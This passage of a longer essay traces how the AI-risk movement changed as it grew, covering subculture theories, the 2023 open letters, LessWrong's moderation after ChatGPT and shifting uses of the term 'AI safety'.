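A message can also lose precision because its most careful supporters want to be heard. The effective altruist Peter Wildeford argued in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014) that listeners will put up with only so much oddness from one person. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might win them over by picking one of these causes and dressing normally. Wildeford thought the evidence for this was not especially strong. *Weirdness points*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, records that the economist Robin Hanson had already advised contrarians to conform in most ways and pick their battles.

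Wildeford suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. If they had all agreed, the public would have heard less about AI risk from the people most used to weighing it against other causes, and careless newcomers would have played no part in that change.

Commenters raised two objections that bear on AI risk. One was that the most valuable supporters so far, such as Tallinn and Musk, judged ideas largely by their content, and that people like them are more willing to listen to someone with unorthodox views. The other was that advocates who tone down their opinions to suit an audience may lose track of what is true. In 2022 Wildeford himself wrote that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted. He thought effective altruism had by then won enough credibility to risk being weird, and he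 counted AI risk among the neglected ideas that its weirdness had brought to attention. If he was right, popularity had made it easier to state the strange version of the case for AI risk, whereas the dilution argument implies that it should have become harder.

Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups, blamed dilution on the channels through which ideas spread. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compared the process to the game in which children whisper a message down a line, except that some channels preserve far more of the message than others. Vaughan judged channels by how many ideas they can carry, how much detail they allow, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker learns what the listener has misunderstood. A long conversation does well on all four criteria,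 while an argument about politics on Twitter does badly on all four.

His main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The philosopher William MacAskill had written a 15-page paper on the subject, which discussed who would take the job otherwise. After he and others explained a simple version to journalists, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

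If each retelling drops one qualification in five, only about a third of the qualifications survive five retellings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Newspapers turned the 2015 open letter into a warning of doom in just one retelling. Careless members can't have been at fault, since leading researchers had signed the letter.

Vaughan also worried about people who have heard a bad version of an idea. He used the awareness/inclination model, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* lists among the simple models that guide the centre's work. The model separates how much people know about an idea from how much they like it. Publicity that makes an idea known without making it attractive can bring in supporters now but reduce the number who will ever join. The centre moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts and conferences. Vaughan said dilution was a common concern,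 meaning that the movement's terms might weaken until they implied little difference from what everyone already did. He wasn't sure the concern was serious.

### Chapman's geeks, mops and sociopaths

The best-known account of how newcomers ruin a group came from outside the debate about AI. In *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015), David Chapman, who writes online about meaning and culture, describes the life cycle of subcultures such as music scenes to explain why they had stopped mattering by about 2000.

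A few creators invent something new, such as a musical genre, a religious sect or a political theory. The fanatics who gather round them don't create much, but they put on events, build websites and give money. Chapman calls both groups geeks, because they love the details.

If people can enjoy the new thing without learning the details, it attracts "mops", from "member of the public". Mops come for a good time and contribute as little as they reasonably can. At first the geeks are pleased, because an audience is flattering and brings in enough money for some creators to quit their day jobs. As the numbers grow, fanatics find that they are working unpaid for people who would rather talk about sport. Mops prefer the songs that sound most like ordinary popular music, so some creators write simpler ones. The fanatics may all give up at this point, and the scene collapses.

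Otherwise the "sociopaths" arrive. Chapman uses the word in a non-clinical sense, for people who see that a scene produces prestige, connections and money that nobody in it knows how to collect. They befriend the creators, copy how they dress and talk, and sell the mops a smoother product at ten times the price. After a couple of years the scene is no longer new or distinctive. The mops drift away, and the sociopaths take what is left and move on.

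Chapman guessed that a scene does best with about six mops to each geek and becomes unworkable above about ten. Geeks can keep mops out by making the scene hard to join, but this limits what it can become. He also thought a scene almost never reaches a mass audience without sociopaths, because creators rarely know how to reach one.

In AI risk, the creators would be writers like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the fanatics would be the people who ran the forums and paid for the research. Owen the pharmacist, who signed because he trusts certain researchers, would be a mop. Bianca the podcaster, who wanted to book the other signers as guests, is a little closer to a sociopath. The simpler songs would be versions of the argument that keep the killer robots and leave out the difficult part about goals.

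The comparison with a band's fans is imperfect because people who support a claim about AI may want a law, and Owen's vote for it counts as much as Bostrom's would. Casual fans want only to enjoy themselves, and the band can ignore their opinions about harmony.

### Alexander's cycle

Scott Alexander called Chapman's essay a classic but had never seen many sociopath takeovers. In *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten, he tried to explain how a movement could turn on itself while all its members stayed honest. He adapted the phases of his cycle from Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of states.

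In the precycle, people take up something odd because they love it, and nobody expects any reward. They argue, but about technical points.

Growth begins when the movement catches on. There are few newsletters, conferences or organisations yet, so anyone with a little talent can start one and become important. Status within a group is normally zero-sum, but in a group that doubles every six months everybody can expect to rise, because new people keep arriving below them. Alexander called this a status Ponzi scheme. For example, an art movement might begin with three people, one who paints, one who writes the manifesto and one who puts on the shows. Ten years later it has ten thousand members, and the three have become a famous painter, a best-selling intellectual and the owner of a chain of galleries, with no reason to fight one another along the way.

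In the third phase, involution, the easy discoveries have been made and there are already five good conferences. Ambitious newcomers expected to rise as their predecessors did, but nobody is joining below them, so they can gain standing only by taking it from others. They accuse the leaders of being insular or deaf to criticism, which may be true but was equally true earlier, when nobody bothered to say so. The movement splits into factions, and ordinary members become embarrassed to belong.

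In the postcycle, people who want easy status stop joining. The movement either settles into institutions with boards and salaries or shrinks back into a hobby.

Chapman and Alexander disagree about the newcomers. In Chapman's account, they want different things than the founders do, and the sociopaths among them exploit everyone else. Alexander thinks they may be just as decent and committed as the founders, and that they behave worse because they arrived too late. In *On geeks, mops, and sociopaths*, a LessWrong discussion from 2024, a commenter brought Chapman's account closer to Alexander's by arguing that the harm in it comes from the creators being pushed out rather than from bad character. The fans who remain may be happy with a scene that no longer produces much of the original music.

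The two accounts also differ on timing. If Chapman is right, the quality of a movement's work should start to fall while its membership is growing fastest. Alexander would expect that period to be friendly and productive, and trouble to start when growth slows. Someone could in principle test this by comparing a forum's best posts with its membership year by year.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Subcultures*, his reply to readers, Alexander dated the rationalists' precycle to 2007 to 2010, growth to 2010 to 2016, involution to 2017 to 2020 and the postcycle to the years after that. The dates are his impressions of a movement he helped to lead, and he assigned them after forming the theory. He hesitated to place effective altruism in the cycle because it still had more money than it could sensibly spend, and *Time* and the *New Yorker* had just published long, flattering profiles of it.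 "Enjoy it while it lasts!" he told its members. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, saw his cryptocurrency exchange collapse three months later.

Alexander conceded that many of his commenters had reinvented Chapman's model. One of them, Laura Creighton, compared the process to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. In Creighton's version, people who love a thing for its own sake leave when people who want status from it arrive. Another, Erusian, thought Alexander had overlooked the loyalists. Once new ideas become hard to find, Erusian argued, members can get ahead by attacking anyone who seems not devoted enough. Erusian imagined a talented AI alignment researcher whose rivals dig up an old remark that alignment might not be the most important thing in the world, but did not know whether this had ever happened.

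A third commenter objected that much of the theory is a truism, because anything that was ever popular must have started small and can't have grown forever. Alexander answered that the change from mutual admiration to mutual attack is not part of the truism, but admitted that someone could make the theory trivial by excluding every movement it doesn't fit. Chapman's account has the same weakness. Both generalised from groups they had known, without counting anything.

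### A thousand supporters become 100,000

Invented numbers help show what the argument depends on. Suppose a movement has 1,000 supporters, and 80% of them can state both the argument for AI risk and the best objection to it. The movement becomes popular and 99,000 more people join, of whom 5% can state both. Now 800 + 4,950 = 5,750 of its 100,000 supporters can do so.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
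| Supporters | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Able to state the argument and its best objection | 800 | 5,750 |
| Share able to do so | 80% | 5.75% |
| Chance that two supporters who meet at random are both able to | 64% | 0.3% |

The average has fallen sharply, but the movement has about seven times as many able supporters as before. Anyone who wants to hire researchers, or find reviewers who will catch mistakes in a paper, should care about the total and be pleased. People who enjoyed the old forum will notice the change in the last row of the table: most chance conversations used to be between two people who knew the subject, and now only about one in 300 is. Early members may sincerely report that the movement has gone downhill even though it has more good thinkers than ever, because those thinkers are harder to find. Separate forums for people who know the subject would solve much of that problem,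 and Yudkowsky had roughly this in mind for technical mailing lists.

The total number of able people can also fall, but only if more of them leave than join. Suppose only 0.5% of the newcomers are able, adding 495 people. If more than 495 of the original 800 then left in disgust, the movement would have fewer able people than it started with. Creighton's version of Gresham's law is therefore a more serious threat than the arrival of careless people alone.

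Chapman's ratios give a gloomier reading. If the able supporters are the geeks, the movement now has more than 16 mops for each geek, well above the ten at which he expected the fanatics to burn out. But his limit applies to mops who need looking after, and people who only sign a letter need little of that.

What the public hears depends on which supporters speak. Suppose television producers interview ten supporters chosen at random. Before the growth, about eight of them would have been able, and afterwards it is more likely than not that none would be. If the movement chose its own spokespeople, it could easily find ten able ones among 5,750. In practice, producers look for people who are famous, available or entertaining, and the example doesn't show whether such people are better or worse than average.

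The most important of the dilution argument's five steps is the claim about how the public and officials judge AI risk. The argument is strong if they judge by averages, weak if they judge by totals, and undecided if they judge by visible spokespeople.

### Experts and fans

Robin Hanson worried about this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said it would be much easier to communicate a small chance of disaster "if there are only the 100 experts, and not the 100,000 fans". Experts can add the right qualifications, he argued, but nobody controls the message once fans are shouting too. He compared AI to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that its time has come. He expected that when the time does come, people will be too used to hearing this to believe it.

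In *Rat Traps* (2024), Sheon Han looked back on rationalist blogs he had admired since 2015. He wrote that when membership is open, the "bottom tranche" of fans can end up representing everyone. He found that imitators had turned useful terms such as "updating" and "Bayesian" into clichés, and he was reluctant to admit to liberal friends that he read the blogs at all. This is one reader's experience, but it is what one would expect if popularity dilutes a movement. However, Han also thought that the recent posts of Yudkowsky, a founder of the movement, were long-winded and condescending, and newcomers can hardly have caused that.

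LessWrong's *Seq Rerun: Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* summarises an essay in which Yudkowsky argued against judging a claim by its worst supporters. Even the strongest idea attracts weak advocates, so defeating them proves nothing about the idea. Another LessWrong post, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, defends a limited version of the practice, using the example of a supposed ancient link between Australians and Zulus. Someone who learns that many people believe in the link for religious reasons can reasonably give less weight to the next person who asserts it, since that person probably has the same reasons, but this is not evidence against the link itself.

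A letter from a stranger should move the legislator, who started with a 10% estimate of AI risk, much less when few of the people who might write to her have studied the argument. Suppose 80% of them are like Ruth, who studied it, and the rest are like Bianca, with the same invented probabilities as before (for Ruth, 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't; for Bianca, 0.5 either way). A letter is then 0.58 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.2, times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, and should raise her estimate to about 20%. If only 5.75% are like Ruth, the ratio falls to about 1.05 and the same letter should raise her estimate to 10.4%.

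Ruth has therefore lost nearly all her influence, even though her reasoning is no worse, because the legislator can't tell her letter from Bianca's. If Ruth can show that she did the work, her letter will carry as much weight as it did before.

### What a small movement lacks

Hanson's own example of experts without fans suggests an answer to the dilution argument. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said that computer security specialists state their warnings cautiously and are roughly right. Most firms reply that they have more urgent business and ignore the warnings. A movement that wants a law passed needs people who will vote, call their representatives and make the experts harder to ignore. Owen can do all of this without knowing the best objection to the argument he endorses. In the worked example, growth added 94,050 supporters like him or Bianca.

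But voters with a vague idea of the danger may back the wrong law. Someone who thinks AI risk is about armed robots might be satisfied by a ban on them, which would do nothing about a system with the wrong goals and an internet connection. The movement needs its theorists to write the bill and to keep enough of the public's trust that voters will accept their version. A larger membership makes that trust harder to keep.

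Small groups also make mistakes that nobody corrects. People who find the opening of an argument silly stop reading, so most of those who finish liked it throughout. Nearly all the people who know the argument best therefore accept it, and would do so even if it were wrong. Talking among themselves doesn't help much, because in experiments, like-minded people who discuss a question often become more confident and more extreme even when they have learned almost nothing.

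In his reply to readers, Alexander observed that outsiders mostly don't bother to think up good criticisms of a small movement, because nobody cares and it feels like bullying. They start criticizing it once it is big enough to seem threatening. A movement that attracts more outsiders like Karnofsky, who pressed the Singularity Institute on tools and agents, will find more of its mistakes.

Keeping careless people out requires somebody to decide who is careless. A test such as stating the best objection to AI risk sounds neutral, but supporters would be grading it, and they might regard the strongest objections as misunderstandings. Barriers can also select for the wrong traits. Han thought that rationalists had come to reward displays of weirdness as well as real weirdness, that they drew on the same short list of books and blogs, and that many of them craved Alexander's approval. Erusian's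 loyalists would do very well under barriers set by such a group, because newcomers who pass them will know the right vocabulary but may be no better at noticing when the group is wrong.

### Hanson drops out of the conversation

Hanson was one of the first careful critics of the argument for AI risk. He shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, and in 2008 the two debated at length whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it overpowered the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it might, but Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, so no one project was likely to get that far ahead.

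Hanson (2022) wrote in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that by June 2022 the conversation about AI risk had become much larger, "but I seem no longer part of it". Nobody in it had engaged him on the subject for years. He conceded that he had read only a small fraction of what others had written since and might be missing something, so he set out his reasoning again and asked readers to point out his mistake.

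He expected AI to spread as energy and transport technology had, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement. If an AI stopped obeying a firm's investors, that would be something like a management coup, which societies already know how to handle. The owners of a dangerous system could carry liability insurance, as drivers do. He thought planning far ahead made sense only if progress came in a few enormous jumps, and he was puzzled that many specialists had given up Yudkowsky's story of a sudden jump but still thought the work was urgent.

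In the 2019 interview, Hanson had attributed his isolation to the movement's success. He said that as soon as Yudkowsky and others had funding and recognition, they "just stopped engaging critics". If someone very prominent made an offhand remark at a conference, they would send people to explain what that person had misunderstood, but they gave less attention to critics who had thought about the question for longer. In 2022 he also noted that far more money was available to advocates than to sceptics.

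If his account is right, the AI risk movement lost a careful critic because it grew, even though no careless newcomers were involved. In 2008 Yudkowsky had few people to argue with who took the question seriously, and Hanson was the best of them. Ten years later the movement had research agendas to pursue and billionaires to persuade, and winning over one economist no longer mattered much. The dilution argument is about supporters, so someone who measured only their reasoning would have missed this loss. Yudkowsky's idea of evaporative cooling describes it better, because a group that stops hearing from its most moderate person will start to see a somewhat less moderate one as the extreme sceptic.

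Hanson has a personal stake in the claim that his arguments were neglected, and others had reasons to move on from them. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and AI has since improved far faster than that would suggest. In the comments on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), one LessWrong reader wrote that he felt little motivation to engage because Hanson was making his own argument for safety instead of answering the arguments for danger. To Hanson, those arguments seemed to keep changing.

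The exclusion wasn't permanent either. Hanson published another essay on AI in 2023, when far more people were arguing about the subject, and readers replied in detail under *Linkpost: What are reasonable AI fears? by Robin Hanson*. But one of his questions from 2019 had become harder to answer as more people joined the debate. He had suggested asking people who believed in AI risk whether they knew anyone who believed in it for the same reasons. If most of them thought their own reasons were unusual, he said, they would share a conclusion but have no common argument to convince the world, and would have to rely on their authority instead.

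## 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT, the open letters and the newcomers

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. Analysts estimated it had 100 million users within two months. Most of them had never read anything about AI risk, but they could now talk to a machine that wrote essays and computer code. In February 2023 Microsoft built similar technology into its Bing search engine, and the company's chief executive announced that a race had begun. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March.

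Over the next eleven weeks, the group of people warning about AI changed. In 2015, a physicist and two businessmen had made the strongest statements, while AI researchers had mostly signed a mild open letter. By the end of May 2023, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as had the heads of three frontier labs.

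### From the pause letter to the one-sentence statement

The first open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules.

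Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, had also signed. The list had just over 1,100 names at the time and has since grown to 31,810. In the first days, pranksters also added the names of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. LeCun replied that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

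Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *TIME* magazine on 29 March, he wrote that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction the next day, people in the room laughed. A mass-market magazine had printed the most uncompromising version of the message available, contrary to the dilution argument that popularity makes a message vaguer.

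On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton was 75 and had spent half a century on neural networks, including the one that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Sceptics had told Hawking and Musk that they didn't understand the technology, but they couldn't plausibly say that to Hinton.

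His case only partly fits the idea of a respectability cascade. Leaving Google made it easier for him to speak, but by his own account he had recently changed his mind about how soon the danger might come, so he was not revealing an opinion he had held for years. Bengio described a similar change after using ChatGPT.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the sentence that both men signed. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name came first and Bengio's second, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Further down were a congressman, Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former UN disarmament official, Angela Kane. According to the center's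 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, so this list, unlike an earlier one, had no fake signatures.

### What each signature committed people to

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | One-sentence statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
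| Request | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| How to tell whether anyone complied | Check whether the labs stopped training | No clear test |

Lab heads could sign the statement and still start training a larger model, but any who signed the letter would have had to stop work or look like hypocrites. No frontier lab paused, so the letter failed to bring about the pause it called for. It is hard to say what would have counted as failure for the statement.

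People who signed the letter endorsed a pause, but not necessarily every reason it gave. Only two of the four dangers it named belong to AI risk, and someone who cared only about jobs could sign it sincerely. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought that the request and the reasons were both wrong, and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

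The signatories signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought a famous letter would attract attention. Some hoped to alert regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Their worries included misinformation, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. At least one, James Koppel, was extremely worried about human extinction and thought even a 1% chance was too high.

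The sample is small, and signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. Even so, it shows how little a reader could infer about AI risk from the list of names. Unlike Bianca, the podcaster, these people weren't following fashion. Many had thought about AI for decades, but the conclusion they had reached was that companies were moving too fast. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, warned in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

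A shorter text avoids many of these disagreements because it gives people less to object to. If a letter makes ten claims and a sympathetic expert has a 90% chance of agreeing with each, independently of the rest, the chance that the expert agrees with all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Experts will sign a letter without agreeing with everything in it, as Vardi did, but each extra sentence still gives some of them a reason to refuse.

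Because it was so short, the statement left out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was and what anyone should do about it. Signers could be thinking of misuse or of loss of control, and could favour anything from a ban to a small research grant. But on whether extinction is a serious possibility, the statement was the more exact of the two texts, because nobody could sign it and say afterwards that they had only meant the risk to jobs. This is partly why pollsters later borrowed its wording.

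The Center for AI Safety explained that it could be hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that the statement would create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. In other words, the organisers hoped to start a preference cascade. Someone who privately worried about extinction but thought colleagues would laugh could now point to Hinton's signature. The list doesn't show how many signers had been hiding such a worry and how many had acquired it since November.

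### Did the lab heads sign for advantage?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were building the technology they had just compared to nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times used the rest of its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

Warning of catastrophe could have served the AI companies' interests in several ways. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. A rich company can comply with strict rules more easily than a start-up can, and two weeks earlier Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, also argues that the company's executives presented safety as a matter of catastrophe and deflected attention from problems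 such as lost jobs.

The usual reply is that most signers had nothing to sell. More than 100 professors of AI signed, and Hinton had just left one of the companies that supposedly stood to gain. Marketing also can't explain why Altman gave a similar warning in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed.

That is good evidence that Altman held the view sincerely at the time, but it doesn't explain why he signed in 2023, since he could have believed the view and also found it useful to endorse. The lab heads signed the statement, which required no sacrifice from them, but not the pause letter, which would have required a large one. They may also have had an innocent reason for refusing to pause, because a company that stops alone merely falls behind. Altman said that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

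A lab head's signature was weak evidence about AI risk, since he might well have signed whether or not the risk was real. It had more effect on what other people could say, because sceptics could no longer ask why anyone should fear a technology when its builders did not.

People who did not sign could equally have been acting out of self-interest. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed but Meta's did not, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong post announcing the statement. Meta was starting to give its models away, and licensing would have made that harder. The earlier opinions of LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Altman are better evidence of what each man believes. LeCun had been dismissing the fear for years before Meta had any such models to protect, and Altman had voiced it before he had a company to promote.

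### Publicity and its backlash

Some people who took AI risk seriously warned in 2023 that so much coverage could cause a backlash. Readers who met a crude version of the argument first might be harder to persuade later, as Vaughan had feared. Others might see "six months" and "extinction" in the same news report, think experts had predicted extinction within six months, and conclude by autumn that the experts had been wrong. The letter made no such forecast, but people remember headlines better. Hanson had foreseen this problem in 2019 with his comparison to space colonisation.

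The organisers of the pause letter listed present and future dangers together to try to build a broad coalition, but part of the backlash came within days from researchers they had cited. The first work in the letter's references was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four published a reply objecting that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds and neglected the harm that companies were already doing.

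Hostile readers also turned up on LessWrong. Moderators reported that, particularly since the *TIME* article, many new users had come to tell members that they were a doomsday cult. One moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable reaction from people who had only just heard such an extreme claim. But the critics were repeating one another, and they were only part of a much larger influx of new users.

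### LessWrong fills up with AI

LessWrong is the best-documented case of what happened to an older community when its subject became popular. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), the moderator Raemon counted posts under each of the site's six main topics, which included AI, rationality and "world modeling" (explaining how some part of the world works). During 2021 no topic made up more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of posts about AI rose sharply while the numbers for other topics stayed roughly level, and much of the time AI posts filled nearly the whole front page.

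This was more than seven months before ChatGPT, so the general public had little to do with it. Raemon thought two gloomy essays by Yudkowsky had frightened people. In the first, from April, Yudkowsky announced that humanity was unlikely to survive and should at least try to die with dignity. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, both impressive, had come out at about the same time. Programmes that trained people for careers in AI safety were also producing their first large groups of graduates. The first wave came largely from the movement's founder and its own recruiting, along with real progress in AI.

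Raemon thought AI might well be the most important problem in the world and wasn't sure that anything had gone wrong. But he worried that people with other interests might see only AI on LessWrong's front page and leave, and that the site would then lose the mixture of subjects that had made it interesting. He also believed the site's advantage in thinking about AI came from its habits of careful reasoning, which newcomers might not pick up if nobody was writing about reasoning any more.

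Some readers were already avoiding the AI posts. One commenter wrote that he read almost none of them. Most seemed at a glance to repeat ideas he had already considered, and because they rarely cited earlier work, he couldn't tell whether they added to it or reinvented it. Another found the gloom so upsetting that he had hidden the topic and was close to giving up the site. But a third, who had been there from the beginning, came almost entirely for the AI posts.

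The moderators responded gently at first. They published a weekend's reading from the Sequences, the long series of essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky had started the site with, and began showing older posts on other topics. In January 2023 they changed the front page to favour rationality and world modeling.

### The moderators raise the bar

The second wave followed ChatGPT and was larger. By April 2023, traffic to LessWrong had doubled in a year. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the moderators wrote that recent arrivals seemed to have come to discuss AI and had no particular attachment to the site's standards of argument. New submissions had worsened, and one moderator reported downvoting many more of them. Some newcomers asked questions that any introduction would have answered. Others proposed to solve the problem by telling an AI to do something that sounded nice, without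 explaining how to make it obey.

Some of the newcomers were careless supporters, as the dilution argument predicts. The moderators had received a batch of posts arguing that nobody would ever manage to make AI safe. One moderator did not strongly disagree with the conclusion but found the posts poorly argued.

The team announced that new users would have to earn a few points from other readers before they could vote, and that their comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. The moderators also began to reject more first posts and sent people with basic questions to separate threads. One moderator recommended that someone whose first attempt failed do about 16 hours of background reading and four hours of hard thought before trying again.

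Ruby, a moderator, described a trade-off between two mistakes, keeping out good posts and letting in bad ones. The right balance depends on how many people arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a moderator lets through one bad post in ten. If ten bad posts arrive each week, readers see one, which the site can easily absorb. If 300 arrive, readers see 30, which might be most of the front page. The moderator then has to be stricter and will inevitably reject some good posts too.

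A site that filters out bad arguments may also filter out arguments its members don't like. The moderators expected every participant to have absorbed the principles of the Sequences and were considering which philosophical positions contributors could take for granted. They turned away the objection that people could simply unplug a dangerous computer, saying that members had already spent hundreds of hours answering it. Commenters pressed them on the difference between repeating an old objection and challenging a basic assumption. One pointed out that a person with a new and good argument shouldn't have to acknowledge the old ones.

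The best evidence for this objection came from the site's own users. The reader who had been there since the beginning argued that the Sequences make strong assumptions about how the brain works, and therefore about what AI will be like, and that these assumptions had aged badly as neural networks succeeded. Raemon agreed that the essays were in some sense out of date, but he was thinking of the mistakes in reasoning they were written to correct. If the reader was right about AI, a test of whether newcomers had absorbed the Sequences could have counted against people who understood neural networks better than Yudkowsky had in 2008.

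The moderators admitted that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and said they tried hard not to reject posts just because they disagreed with them. They also promised to publish the rejected posts with reasons, so that anyone could check their decisions. This was a better safeguard than most publications offer, but it depended on someone wanting to read many rejected posts by strangers.

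This is good evidence that the average newcomer wrote worse posts than the average member. It doesn't show that the site's best work got worse, because the moderators were describing the submissions they had to sort, and their only measure of quality was their own judgment. One commenter who complained that average quality had fallen over the years said he did not mean the top tenth of contributors.

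### What the posts were about

To measure one part of the change, a group of researchers later collected the 884 English-language posts that LessWrong users had labelled "ai-risk" or "alignment" in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it. From a close reading of a small sample, they distinguished two kinds of concern. Abstract risk meant a future superintelligence with the wrong goals, such as a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Tangible risk meant the misuse of existing systems, for example to write malware or make bombs.

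Nobody could classify 884 long essays by hand in reasonable time, so the researchers wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind of concern and used a language model to turn them, and the posts, into lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each post they calculated

score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest typical sentence + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32,

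once for abstract risk and once for tangible risk. The higher score decided the category. To check the method, three people read 40 of the posts and agreed on the right answer for each. The program matched them 85% of the time. Any two of the human readers had agreed with each other only about 80% of the time before they discussed the posts, which suggests that many posts mix the two concerns.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterward, so most posts were still about abstract risk. The shift remained when the researchers dropped posts that were hard for the program to classify. They found a smaller change around the release of GPT-4, but it faded under the strictest version of that check.

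The researchers also concluded that the forum had not split into two camps, because 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds. That figure is hard to believe if it covers everyone, because about 450 people wrote the posts and nearly all of them would have had to write exactly two, one of each kind. Perhaps the researchers counted only people who had written several. When they kept only the clearest examples of each kind, the overlap fell to 2.3%, but few authors can have had more than one post left by then. Readers had trouble telling the categories apart, which is better evidence against two camps.

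The study measured theme, not quality of reasoning, so a brilliant essay about paperclips would score much the same as a foolish one. It also didn't separate newcomers from old members, so the shift could have come from veterans who now had real systems to write about. The shift still matters for how precise the message was, because after ChatGPT a LessWrong post about "AI risk" was more likely to concern a person misusing a chatbot, which in most cases could not threaten humanity's survival.

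### What happened to the word "safety"

LessWrong could turn newcomers away, but nobody could control how people used the phrase "AI safety". As it spread to companies, universities and governments, it came to mean different things in each.

The field of AI safety grew out of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concern with human extinction, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Many of its researchers still use the term mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they should stop, and that any research aimed at preventing harm from AI should count. Work on biased algorithms or stolen data would then belong to the field as much as work on superintelligence. They think most researchers would accept this definition if asked, even though many don't follow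 it in practice. It would make "AI safety" a less precise name for concern about AI risk, but they propose it so that each project is judged by how much harm it prevents.

Engineers have the opposite complaint, that AI researchers were the careless newcomers. In aviation or defence, "safety" has long had a strict meaning tied to agreed limits on how often a system may fail. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of using the word without adopting those limits.

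People in the movement worried most that companies might use the word "safety" to sell things. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), published on LessWrong five months before ChatGPT, began with the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a two-acre butterfly reserve and millions on advertisements about it. Environmentalists call this greenwashing. Scholl expected that as more money and attention flowed to AI safety, more people would present ordinary products as contributions to it. He thought this had already started, citing a new company that was training AI to operate every piece of software in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

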